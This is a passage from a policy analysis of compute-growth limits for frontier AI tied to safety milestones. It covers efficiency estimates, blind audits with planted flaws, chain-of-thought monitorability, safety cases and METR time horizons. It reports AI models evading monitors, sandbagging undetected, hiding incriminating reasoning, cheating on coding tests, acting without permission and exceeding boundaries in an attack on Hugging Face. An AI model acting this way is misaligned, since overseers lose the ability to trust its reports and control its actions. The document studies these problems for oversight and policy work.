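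Other estimates are much higher. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks onto one scale and found a gain of about sixfold a year, with a range from no gain to 50-fold. Anson Ho, the study's lead researcher, later gave a personal best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a median estimate of 16-fold and a weighted average of about 60-fold, and its author expects around 20-fold over the next year. These last figures describe catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to match an existing ability, and may not apply to advancing the frontier.

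The estimates vary so much partly because public data are limited. To separate the effect of scale from the effect of algorithms, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama. Llama 2 implied a gain of fourfold a year and Llama 3.1 implied 20-fold. The estimates also cover only past progress, and METR (2026) finds it credible that AI systems have begun to speed up algorithmic progress but hard to tell by how much.

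| Yearly gain in efficiency | Growth in effective compute after five years at a fixed 0.2 OOM | Allowance that would hold effective compute level |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 320-fold | −0.30 OOM |
| 3× | 2,400-fold | −0.48 OOM |
| 10× | 1 million-fold | −1.0 OOM |
| 50× | 3 billion-fold | −1.7 OOM |

(The lower rows show how sensitive the result is to the estimate. Few people would expect a 50-fold gain to repeat itself five years running.)

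In every row, the limit must fall to hold effective compute level. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), a researcher at the same institute, likewise argues that a government that bans training above a threshold must lower the threshold once developers can build dangerous models beneath it. Efficiency gains also bring such models within reach of small clusters that nobody monitors. If progress continued unabated, a single consumer graphics chip might eventually be enough to build one, and limits on compute would stop working.

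A regulator could account for efficiency gains by subtracting the estimated gain from g each year. Nardo's footprint rule does something similar for major advances. But the estimates range from 2-fold to 50-fold, or 0.3 to 1.7 OOM. That 1.4 OOM difference is more than three times the distance between the floor and the maximum in the worked illustration, so the choice of estimate would affect the limit more than all the safety evidence combined.

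### Whether a compute limit would also slow algorithms

These calculations assume that algorithms improve at the same pace with or without a limit. A limit might slow progress, because researchers need compute to test ideas and some ideas help only in large models.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed. Together, the tested improvements reduced the compute needed at that scale by only about eightfold. They then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute to reach a modest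 score and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, the Transformer's advantage was several hundredfold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes whose benefits grow with scale account for 88% of the efficiency gains, counted in orders of magnitude. The larger is the move to Transformers, and the other is a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that pattern holds, much of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from running a few old ones on more compute. They conclude that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

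The weak point is the extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the experiments stopped at about 10¹⁸ FLOP, while the conclusions extend five orders of magnitude further. Ho also suspects that much of the measured progress comes from better training data, which developers could still buy or generate under a limit on the size of training runs.

Whitfill and colleagues reach a stronger conclusion from a mathematical model. They measure ability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI system can complete at a given success rate. In the model, ability depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve according to how much compute goes into experiments. After an adjustment period, algorithmic efficiency grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental compute. If total research compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. Using OpenAI's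 spending forecasts, in which compute growth slows after about 2028, they project that AI will complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate in 2033, rather than in 2029 as the simple trend suggests. They tested one part of the theory on two families of open AI models and found a roughly linear relationship, which they call consistent with the theory but not decisive.

In this model, growth in effective compute depends heavily on which compute is limited. Suppose algorithms improve threefold a year while research compute grows fivefold. If the limit of 0.2 OOM a year covered experiments as well as training runs, the efficiency gain would fall from 0.48 to about 0.14 OOM a year, and effective compute would grow about 48-fold in five years. If the limit covered only single training runs, experiments could keep growing and the five-year increase would stay near 2,400-fold.

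But the model assumes that experiments need compute above all, and that more researchers, human or artificial, could not make up for a shortage of it. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) gives reasons to doubt this. It catalogues 36 innovations used to train the leading open models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimates the compute behind each one. Capping compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would still have allowed about half of them, as would a cap of eight Nvidia H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways to do the same calculation.

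His figures cover only published experiments and leave out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale, so they may understate the compute that innovations need. On the other hand, researchers under a cap would try to use less compute. The compute behind a typical innovation was growing about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. That is still a thousandth of the starting limit in the worked illustration, so a limit on single runs would hardly interfere with the discovery of new methods.

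These findings conflict less than they appear to. The experiments behind the original Transformer took only about 4×10¹⁹ FLOP, but its advantage seems to have grown as developers scaled it up. A limit on the size of training runs might therefore delay the benefits of discoveries without affecting the discoveries themselves. Calero adds that some methods are hard to discover at small scale. For example, training a model to reason step by step would not have worked on a model the size of GPT-2.

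The most recent evidence from inside a company comes from METR, which assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to a summary on the website Globaia. But Anthropic's compute is growing, so the finding is weak evidence about a company whose compute a regulator has capped.

### Steps or a continuous scale

The worked illustration uses steps, in which a milestone is either met or not. Steps are easy to write into a law, and a company knows exactly what it must achieve. But moving from 0.2 to 0.4 makes next year's limit 58% larger, so a developer just short of a milestone has a strong reason to tune its models to the test or pressure the certifier. Once past the milestone, it gains nothing from further safety work until the next one is within reach.

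Adjusting the allowance in steps also magnifies small errors. Ho and colleagues built a detector that reports a sudden acceleration in AI ability when the pace of progress at least doubles. On real data, it found that progress had sped up 1.95-fold from around April 2024. A rule triggered by a doubling would have left the allowance unchanged, but a slightly different mix of benchmarks might have triggered it. If the allowance instead fell in proportion to the acceleration, 1.95 and 2 would have had almost the same effect.

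A drawback of a continuous scale is that someone must put a number on the evidence, which is feasible for the pace of progress. But people still disagree about what counts as success in understanding a model, so a continuous scale there would suggest more precision than anyone has.

### Upward-only or two-way movement

If the allowance can only rise, as with the limit Pachocki describes, a company loses nothing by reporting bad news. But the authority can never undo a mistaken certification, so a careful authority would certify slowly.

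Letting the permitted growth rate fall as well as rise helps correct mistakes, but it also gives developers a reason to hide incidents. In the worked illustration, an incident lowers the next year's limit by 60% compared with what it would otherwise have been, so a developer that discovered and reported a dangerous behaviour in its own model would face that cut. One remedy is to make the cut much larger for incidents that come to light without the developer reporting them.

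The incentives also depend on whether companies share one allowance. With a shared allowance, a safety breakthrough at one company lets its rivals grow faster too, so each has reason to let the others do the research. An accident at one company also penalizes its rivals, which gives them all a stake in one another's safety. Individual allowances, as in Calero's offer of extra research compute for an approved safety case, keep the reward with the company that did the work, but also give it a reason to keep its safety methods secret.

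### When no evidence arrives

Safety research progresses unpredictably, so in many years the authority may have no milestone to certify. In the worked illustration, the allowance stays unchanged in those years, which is why the limit grew by 0.4 in year three. If the allowance instead returned to 0.2 whenever a year passed without a milestone, the limit would grow by 0.2 in year three, the five allowances would add up to 1.0, and the limit would end at 10²⁸ FLOP, the same as the fixed limit. The whole difference between the illustrated limit and the fixed limit therefore comes from the rule for years without a milestone.

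The default also determines who gains from delay. If the allowance stays high without new evidence, companies have little reason to hurry and benefit from a slow certifier. If it falls to zero, they have a strong incentive to pay for safety research and press for quick decisions, but a hostile or understaffed authority can stop growth by doing nothing. Calero suggests an intermediate design in which the authority forecasts progress and publishes a path in advance, and limits on growth tighten or loosen along that path unless someone overrides it.

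If a milestone's credit shrank a little each year, companies would need fresh evidence to keep expanding their compute quickly, but a year without any would not stop the industry's growth. Regular renewal also makes sense because a test that gave good assurance about last year's models may give less about this year's.

### Delay between evidence and change

In computer simulations, Ho and colleagues could usually detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months. In three months, training compute grows by about 50% at the unrestricted rate and by about 26% at an allowance of 0.4. If the authority changes the allowance only once a year, its response can be delayed by many more months. It should therefore apply cuts at once and leave increases for the annual review.

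Fast cuts, however, would often be wrong. Ho and colleagues' detector reported an acceleration in an average of 38% of simulations that had none. A regulator who ran it once a year would raise a false alarm in roughly two of every five years without an acceleration. In the worked illustration, each false alarm could remove 0.4 OOM of permitted growth, which developers would never recover under the formula. Ho and colleagues recommend using their method to flag possible accelerations for people to investigate. A brief hold that lapses unless other evidence confirms the alarm would fit that advice better than an automatic year-long cut.

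### Unused allowance

The basic formula sets each year's limit by multiplying the previous year's, whether or not anyone trained a model that large, so unused growth carries forward automatically. In the worked illustration, a company that trained nothing for three years could go straight from a run of 10²⁷ FLOP to one of 10²⁸. If it had trained a model at each yearly limit, the same tenfold increase would have taken three steps, with time to examine each new model.

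The authority could instead multiply the size of the company's last actual run, so that unused growth expired. Every company would then have reason to train the largest permitted model each year, even if it did not need one, to protect its future allowance. A compromise is to let unused growth accumulate but forbid any run more than, say, 2.5 times as large as the company's previous largest.

Barnett describes a budget for total compute that resets either at fixed intervals, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month, or after an audit confirms that nobody used the compute for prohibited work. Resetting at fixed intervals stops companies from saving up compute, but a project that straddles the end of a month can draw on two months' allowance. Resetting only after an audit lets the authority check past use before it releases more.

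### Overhang

The overhang, or unused potential, that builds up under a limit depends on what the rule restricts. Under a FLOP limit, developers can use better algorithms immediately, so the overhang consists mainly of money and chips. Under a perplexity limit, better algorithms also add to the overhang, because developers cannot use them to pass the limit.

In a reply to *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, one participant argued that the limit should rise slightly faster than hardware improves, so that the overhang closes slowly. If the limit rose at the same pace as hardware, a large overhang would last as long as the limit did, and somebody could rush ahead of everyone else at any time. Another participant thought that stopping people from exploiting an overhang might still be easier than making AI safe in a hurry. Concern about overhang favours setting the floor above the pace of hardware improvement,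 whereas concern about algorithms favours setting it well below zero.

A short pause could leave less time at the dangerous stage, which is Calero's critical window. In an invented example, ability normally advances by 1.2 OOM of effective compute a year, and the dangerous stage runs from 0.6 to 1.8 OOM above today's models. Developers pause for six months, starting now, then use the overhang to advance at twice the normal pace until they are back on the old path.

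| Case | Enters the dangerous stage | Leaves it | Time inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Month 6 | Month 18 | 12 months |
| Six-month pause, full rebound | Month 9 | Month 18 | 9 months |
| Six-month pause, no rebound | Month 12 | Month 24 | 12 months |
| Half the normal pace throughout | Month 12 | Month 36 | 24 months |

The pause does harm only if the rebound is still under way when the dangerous stage begins. If developers catch up before then, they spend the usual 12 months in that stage. Calero expects the rebound to be incomplete, so a full return to the old path is the worst case. The growth formula also slows a rebound, because raising the allowance from zero to 0.4 lets the limit rise only 2.5-fold in the first year, however much money and hardware developers have in reserve.

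He adds two caveats, one of which concerns limits that last several years. Chipmakers improve their products partly through practice and high volume, so if a long cap reduced demand for AI chips, hardware would improve more slowly and the overhang would grow less than in a simple projection. His case against short pauses still holds, because six months is too short for chip design to respond, but the caveat strengthens the case for long, gradual limits. It applies only if demand falls, however. Under a cap on research, companies could still buy chips to serve customers, and those sales might be enough to keep chipmakers improving.

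His other caveat does weaken the argument against short pauses. AI companies already want more chips than they can get. If customers use every chip freed from research, a company leaving a pause has no idle stock and must take capacity back from paying users. That would slow the rebound and move the outcome towards the third row of the table, where the pause loses no time at the dangerous stage and gains six months before it. Algorithms improved during the pause could still produce some rebound. Calero says it is hard to be confident about any of this, and he supports the overhang argument with stylised curves, not data from an actual slowdown.

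Calero warns that spending longer at the dangerous stage without doing useful safety work gives thieves more time to steal powerful models and lets dangerous abilities spread beyond the leading companies. A limit that held developers at that stage for 24 months would therefore help only if they spent the extra year making their models safer.

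## Safety research milestones that could permit faster growth

An authority can reward developers for making their models safer only if it can tell that they have done so. A usable milestone therefore needs a test that outsiders can run on models the developer did not choose, and a pass mark that nobody can change after seeing the results. A goal such as "understand models better" is too vague to certify. Candidates include interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), the monitoring of a model's written reasoning, and the safety case that Calero would accept in exchange for more compute.

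### Interpretability

A trained model consists of billions of numbers that no person wrote. A single artificial neuron usually responds to a jumble of unrelated concepts, so studying neurons one at a time reveals little. Researchers instead use sparse autoencoders, a technique from signal processing, to find combinations of neurons, called features, that each respond to one recognisable idea. Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) gives the example of "genres of music that express discontent".

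Researchers can also turn a feature up or down. When Anthropic amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge in unrelated conversations. Features link into circuits, which show the steps of a calculation. If a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which combines with "capital" to activate "Austin".

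One possible milestone is coverage, the share of a model's features that researchers have mapped. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts, in which case the map was at most about 3% complete. Nobody could certify a percentage without knowing the true total, which is unknown. Coverage also has little direct connection to safety. Amodei concedes that a complete list of features and circuits would not reduce any risk until people could use it to find problems in a model.

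His goal for Anthropic is closer to a usable milestone. He wants interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though he puts no number on "reliably" or "most". He expects a scan that could diagnose even very advanced models to take 5 to 10 years from 2025. In the same essay, he expected AI equal to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027. If it arrives that early, the scan would come too late. He also opposed making such scans compulsory at that stage because it was unclear what a law should require of companies, a problem that anyone drafting a growth milestone would also have to solve.

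### Blind audits

One solution is a blind audit, in which one team deliberately trains a flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Anthropic ran such an exercise before Amodei wrote his essay. A red team planted a problem (his example is a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks), several blue teams identified it, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. Amodei does not report how many teams took part or how many failed. Even with those figures, an exercise built around one flaw can show that detection is possible but not how often it succeeds.

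*AuditBench* (2026) is much broader, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour, such as flattering deference to the user, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. None of the models discloses its behaviour when asked directly. An AI agent, rather than human teams, audits the models, and the researchers vary its tools to see which ones help.

The agent did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. The most effective ones had other AI models write a wide range of prompts for the model under audit. Interpretability tools helped in some cases. A blind audit is therefore an imperfect milestone for rewarding understanding, because a developer could pass it with well-chosen prompts and still have little idea how its model works.

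Black-box methods might be enough for an authority that only wants to find flaws, but they depend on the model behaving badly while it is being tested. Amodei compares questioning a model about deception to asking a suspected terrorist whether he is one. A model that could recognise an audit might pass every black-box test, which is when examining its internals would matter most.

The audit results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than models that learned it from demonstrations, and more effective training against confessing made audits harder still. Test designers therefore affect the difficulty of the test when they choose a training method, perhaps without meaning to. A 90% detection rate is a lesser achievement on models that are easy to audit than on models that are hard to audit.

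Some researchers doubt that interpretability will ever be reliable enough. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply to Amodei, argues that neither interpretability nor black-box testing is likely to give high confidence that a model is not deceptive. It recommends combining several methods, including staged situations that tempt a model into revealing its intentions and further training that makes a model more forthcoming. If that is right, a milestone that requires interpretability alone to be reliable might never be met, and the compute limit tied to it would in effect be permanent. A milestone that accepts any detection method would be easier to meet but would give less assurance about models that behave differently when tested.

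### Monitoring a model's reasoning

Chain-of-thought monitors are useful only if a model's written reasoning is honest. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* why it might be. If developers reward only the outcome and never judge the reasoning itself, training gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. OpenAI hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from customers largely to avoid pressure to make it presentable.

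This property, which researchers call monitorability, is easier to measure than understanding. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose three families of tests and a score called g-mean². In statistics, the square of the g-mean is the product of two rates: the share of bad cases a monitor catches and the share of innocent cases it clears. A monitor that gets 90% of each right scores 0.81, and a monitor that flags everything scores zero. An authority could write a score like this into a rule.

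In April 2026 Guan and colleagues released most of their test data and the scoring code. Outsiders can now check a company's score, but developers can also tune their models to the published questions, so an official test would need new ones.

Events at OpenAI in 2026 show how quickly a good score can go out of date. In March, OpenAI judged that models' control over their reasoning was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at that time. It had measured how well models followed users' instructions about the form of their reasoning. Larger models did this better, but longer reasoning and further training after pretraining weakened the ability.

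In September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra disclosed that the model was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling its reasoning and less likely to write down anything incriminating. The trade news site Forkast reports that the control measure rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card as describing a "substantial decrease" in monitorability.

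When testers pushed Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside innocent-looking reasoning, and it reports that Astra was better aligned than Sol, with about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

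The last figure is hard to interpret because, if the monitor behind those flags relied on the model's written reasoning, a model that wrote down less would be flagged less often even if it behaved no better. Falling monitorability weakens the other safety evidence as well as lowering the monitoring score.

Pachocki gives three reasons for the decline. First, models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers have to supervise some of those messages. Second, models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, better pretraining has made them much smarter even when they write out no reasoning. The third reason complicates his November proposal to hold models at a perplexity limit until people can monitor them better. The pretraining advances that bring a model closer to such a limit also make its reasoning less informative, so developers would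 have to keep improving their monitoring just to keep it from getting worse.

Astra raises a related concern because it uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and so allow more calculation before the model writes anything. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, since competitors might extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a LessWrong post, gives a very high chance that within a year monitoring models by reading their reasoning will no longer serve OpenAI's purposes.

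A monitorability milestone therefore has to apply to a particular model. Researchers keep an interpretability method even if it works less well on the next model, but monitorability can disappear as soon as a developer changes a model's architecture or training. The growth formula handles this loss badly because withdrawing a credit does not reverse the growth it has already allowed. If Sol's readable reasoning had earned a credit of 0.2 OOM for one year, the authority would have to subtract 0.2 OOM after Astra's release to undo that growth.

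A company could also undermine monitorability by training models to write reasoning that monitors approve of in order to score well. The scores would rise while the reasoning became less truthful. A monitorability milestone would therefore need a rule against rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself, and inspectors would need training records to enforce it. Pachocki hopes to combine reading a model's reasoning with monitors that have direct access to its internal activity. This could produce the successor to today's monitors that he gives as an example of a milestone.

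### Safety cases

Safety cases like those in Calero's plan are arguments that industries where failures can kill people were using before the idea was applied to AI, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to AI developers, who should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop as well as deploy.

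A safety case starts from one specific claim, such as "this training run will not let the model reach the internet". The developer breaks the claim into smaller ones and supports each with evidence. A critic can then challenge a particular step, which is hard to do when a company gives only a general assurance that it takes safety seriously.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. In reinforcement learning, developers reward a model for succeeding at tasks, and this stage has produced several recent incidents. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they are harder to make rigorous for AI than for aircraft or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of ability.

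卜 (Bu), in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes the guidelines in detail. A case has to cover three layers of protection:

- **Alignment training.** Reviewers check that the training tasks do not reward cheating, and track whether the model changes its behaviour when it recognises a test.
- **Containment.** The company repeatedly attacks its own test environments to find ways out, and stores records of what the model did in a form that nobody can alter.
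- **Monitoring.** A live system looks for known kinds of misbehaviour, and training stops automatically if staff leave a priority alert unanswered past a deadline.

Another employee then looks for flaws in the case and writes a dissenting report, and the training team has to respond. Each senior reviewer can veto the run. Approval depends on the evidence remaining valid rather than on a date, so if somebody discovers a problem that undermines the case, such as a new security hole, the company must be ready to pause every affected run at once.

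The layers protect against one another's failures only if they fail separately. Suppose each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If a single cause could defeat all three, the chance could be as high as one in ten. A model that recognises tests and controls its written reasoning could undermine the evidence for both alignment and monitoring, so Astra's decline in monitorability matters even for a safety case that appears to have several independent layers.

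The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not a model's later use inside or outside the company. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to each new stage. The company also considers it responsible to run frontier training without live internet access, since it cannot yet rely on alignment alone. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz doubted whether the guidelines would be enough but thought that full implementation would be far better than current practice.

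A safety case fits a growth rule less well than an audit score does. It is an argument that one system is safe in one setting, which is a reasonable basis for approving a training run but a much weaker basis for deciding how fast a whole industry should grow over the next year. It therefore suits Calero's design, in which a company earns a larger research allowance of its own, better than an allowance that all companies share.

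### A sample milestone

A blind audit is the easiest of these candidates to write as a rule. The draft rule below is hypothetical and uses the growth allowances from the earlier worked example.

| Term | Draft rule |
|---|---|
| Test models | An independent laboratory copies the developer's newest model 90 times. It trains a different hidden flaw into 61 of the copies and gives the other 29 harmless extra training. |
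| Secrecy | The developer does not see the flaws or the training methods beforehand. The laboratory uses several methods, including training against confession. |
| Task | The developer's auditors submit one diagnosis for each copy: a named flaw, or none. |
| Pass mark | The auditors correctly name at least 59 of the 61 flaws and report a flaw in no more than 3 of the 29 clean copies. |
| Reward | The developer's growth allowance rises by 0.2 OOM for one year. |
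| Expiry | The certificate lapses after 12 months. It lapses sooner if the developer trains a model with more than 2.5 times the compute, changes the architecture substantially or discovers a serious flaw that the audit method missed. |
| Retakes | The developer may take the test once a year, with new flaws each time. |

The pass mark is two or fewer misses out of 61 because a method that finds 90% of such flaws would do that well only about 4.9% of the time. A pass is therefore good evidence that a method finds more than 90%. Even a method that finds 95% would pass only about two times in five, while one that finds 98% would pass nearly nine times in ten.

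The limit on retakes matters for the same reason. A developer whose method finds only 90% of flaws would have a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts.

Using 61 different flaws makes the test expensive, but reusing a few would weaken it. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 kinds of behaviour. If an auditing method tended to catch either every model with a given behaviour or none of them, the 56 models would amount to only 14 separate tests. A perfect score would then show, at the same level of confidence, only that the method finds at least 81% of flaws.

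The clean copies prevent auditors from passing by flagging every model. The 2.5-fold compute limit matches one year's growth at the highest allowance of 0.4 OOM, so a certificate from one model covers only about the next generation.

### From planted flaws to real ones

A pass would show that the developer's auditors can find most flaws of the kind the laboratory planted, in a model of the present size. It would not show that the developer's model is safe, because real flaws may be quite different. Each planted flaw is a single behaviour that somebody thought of and added at the end of training, whereas real flaws can develop gradually throughout training, in forms nobody imagined.

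Pachocki gives an example from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. The agents did not try to manipulate people, but they ignored other boundaries and acted against the spirit of their training. The flaw lay in how they extended that training to a new situation, and an auditor looking for a secret loyalty or a fixed bad habit could easily miss it.

How much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden flaw depends almost entirely on how often the audit catches real flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model has a 20% chance of containing a serious hidden flaw and that the audit wrongly flags 10% of clean models. The table shows the chance that the model has such a flaw even though the audit found nothing.

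| Share of real flaws that the audit finds | Chance of a serious flaw after a clean audit |
|---|---|
| 90%, as with planted flaws | 2.7% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 10% | 20% |

In the bottom row, the authority has learned nothing from the audit, although the developer passed the same test as in the top row. A 90% chance of finding each flaw is also less reassuring if a model has many flaws. With ten separate flaws, the chance of finding all of them would be about 35%.

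The laboratory could narrow the gap by including flaws that arose by accident. When a company finds a real problem in one of its models, it could provide an earlier copy for auditors who have not heard about the problem. These cases are more realistic, but they include only flaws that somebody eventually found.

It is also hard to know whether a result will hold for more capable models. Pachocki writes that nobody has a satisfactory theory of how models generalise from their training to new situations, and that one is unlikely soon without help from more powerful AI. Without such a theory, an authority would have to rely on experiments. It could require the developer to freeze its auditing method before training a new model, then run the same method on that model with new flaws. If the method found 98% of flaws in one generation and 97% in the next, the authority would have some reason to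 trust it for one more step. If the rate fell from 98% to 80%, the credit should lapse.

This check is possible only after the new model exists, so the authority has to permit one step of growth before it learns whether the method still works. Small steps limit how much can go wrong in the meantime. OpenAI reported a reassuring finding in March 2026 and warned about Astra only six months later, in September, which suggests that a 12-month expiry date might be too long.

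### Paying for safety research with compute

Calero's commercial argument for rewarding safety work with compute also applies to the sample milestone. A research director could justify spending on audits to colleagues who care only about capability, because passing would let the company train a larger model. Amodei has looked for other commercial reasons, such as selling explainable models to mortgage lenders, who must by law explain their decisions. But every frontier developer wants a larger model.

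The reward could also distort the research it is meant to encourage, because companies would fund whatever the test measures. The sample test does not measure security, misuse by customers or models that exceed their instructions. Since black-box tools did best in AuditBench, a company might fund better prompt generators and cut its interpretability team, even if interpretability mattered more in the long run.

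David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches and then resigned, gave a similar warning. He argued that people need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws, at the culture of the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz includes his statement in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* and adds that people determined to game a rule will always manage it. That objection applies to every rule, however, and a secret test that uses new flaws each year is harder to game than a written assurance.

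Companies sometimes act on safety findings without such a reward. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been less honest than its predecessor about its own actions and had gone ahead with tasks without permission. Altman called this a normal decision about a model that would not have served users well. That suggests companies already have reason to fix faults that customers notice. Compute would be a more useful reward for work on faults that customers would not notice, such as a hidden tendency that appears only in rare circumstances.

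Another objection is that safety research and capability research overlap. Pachocki's examples are training on human feedback, which made the first AI assistants possible, and the monitoring of reasoning, which grew out of work on more capable reasoning models. If a company earned more compute for an advance that also made its models more capable, it would speed up from both the advance and the extra compute. But if some safety methods can emerge only from work on more capable models, a very strict limit could delay the milestone meant to loosen it.

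These objections are reasons to keep the reward small and to let a company lose it through failures elsewhere. In the worked illustration, a serious incident reduces permitted growth by twice as much as a milestone adds, so a company that passed its audit but neglected security would lose more growth than it gained if the neglect led to an incident that was discovered.

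## Evaluation results and incidents that could slow growth

Developers want to pass tests that raise their compute limit, but they also benefit if their newest model scores badly on a test of dangerous abilities or if nobody outside the company hears about an accident. Because developers run many of the tests and keep most of the records, a rule that slows growth has to rely on evidence from the companies it would restrict.

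### From test results to a number

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of this kind. METR has skilled people do each task and records how long they take. The model then attempts the same tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a set of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time. In its simplest form the curve is

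p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%. If h is 8 hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 89% of one-hour tasks and 20% of 32-hour tasks.

A trigger compares h with a threshold the authority set in advance. For example, a growth allowance of 0.4 OOM a year might fall by 0.1 if a model's horizon passes 8 hours (a working day), by another 0.1 at 40 hours (a working week), and to zero at 160 hours (about a working month).

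### Three readings of one model

In June 2026 METR (2026) ran its suite on GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using a strategy that the task forbids, to improve the score. It usually counts such attempts as failures. It also calculated the results with those attempts discarded and with them counted as successes, and the three results would lead to three different limits on compute growth.

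| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon (95% interval) | Sample thresholds crossed | Next year's allowance | Growth in the compute limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | 8 hours | 0.3 OOM | 2-fold |
| Discard | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | 8 and 40 hours | 0.2 OOM | 1.6-fold |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | 8, 40 and 160 hours | 0 | None |

The readings differ so much because the model did well on the hardest tasks if the cheating counts, and the estimated horizon is very sensitive to success rates on those tasks. With b again at 1, a model that solves 40% of 16-hour tasks has a horizon of about 11 hours. At 90% the horizon is 144 hours, and at 95% it is 304. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR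 with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

METR considers none of the three figures in the table a robust measurement, but an automatic rule would have had to use one of them. METR instead used its judgement, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, and concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

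METR's usual convention of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for ranking models but awkward for a slowdown rule. A model that cheats more gets a lower score and moves further from the threshold, even if it could have solved the tasks honestly. Counting cheating as success is also flawed, because finding a hidden answer is a different skill from doing the work. A better rule would set the convention before testing and treat a high rate of cheating as adverse evidence in itself. The authority would also have to set the prompts in advance, because METR believes the wording of instructions affects how often models cheat.

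The UK government recommends defining thresholds so that "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree" on whether a model had met them. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) cites this recommendation while reviewing complaints that AI companies' own capability thresholds are too vague to work as triggers. The 40-hour threshold was precise, but without an agreed rule on cheating, observers with the same data could still disagree about whether GPT-5.6 Sol had crossed it.

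### How much error a threshold must allow for

Cheating is only one source of error. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. That interval starts below the lowest of the three sample thresholds and ends above the middle one.

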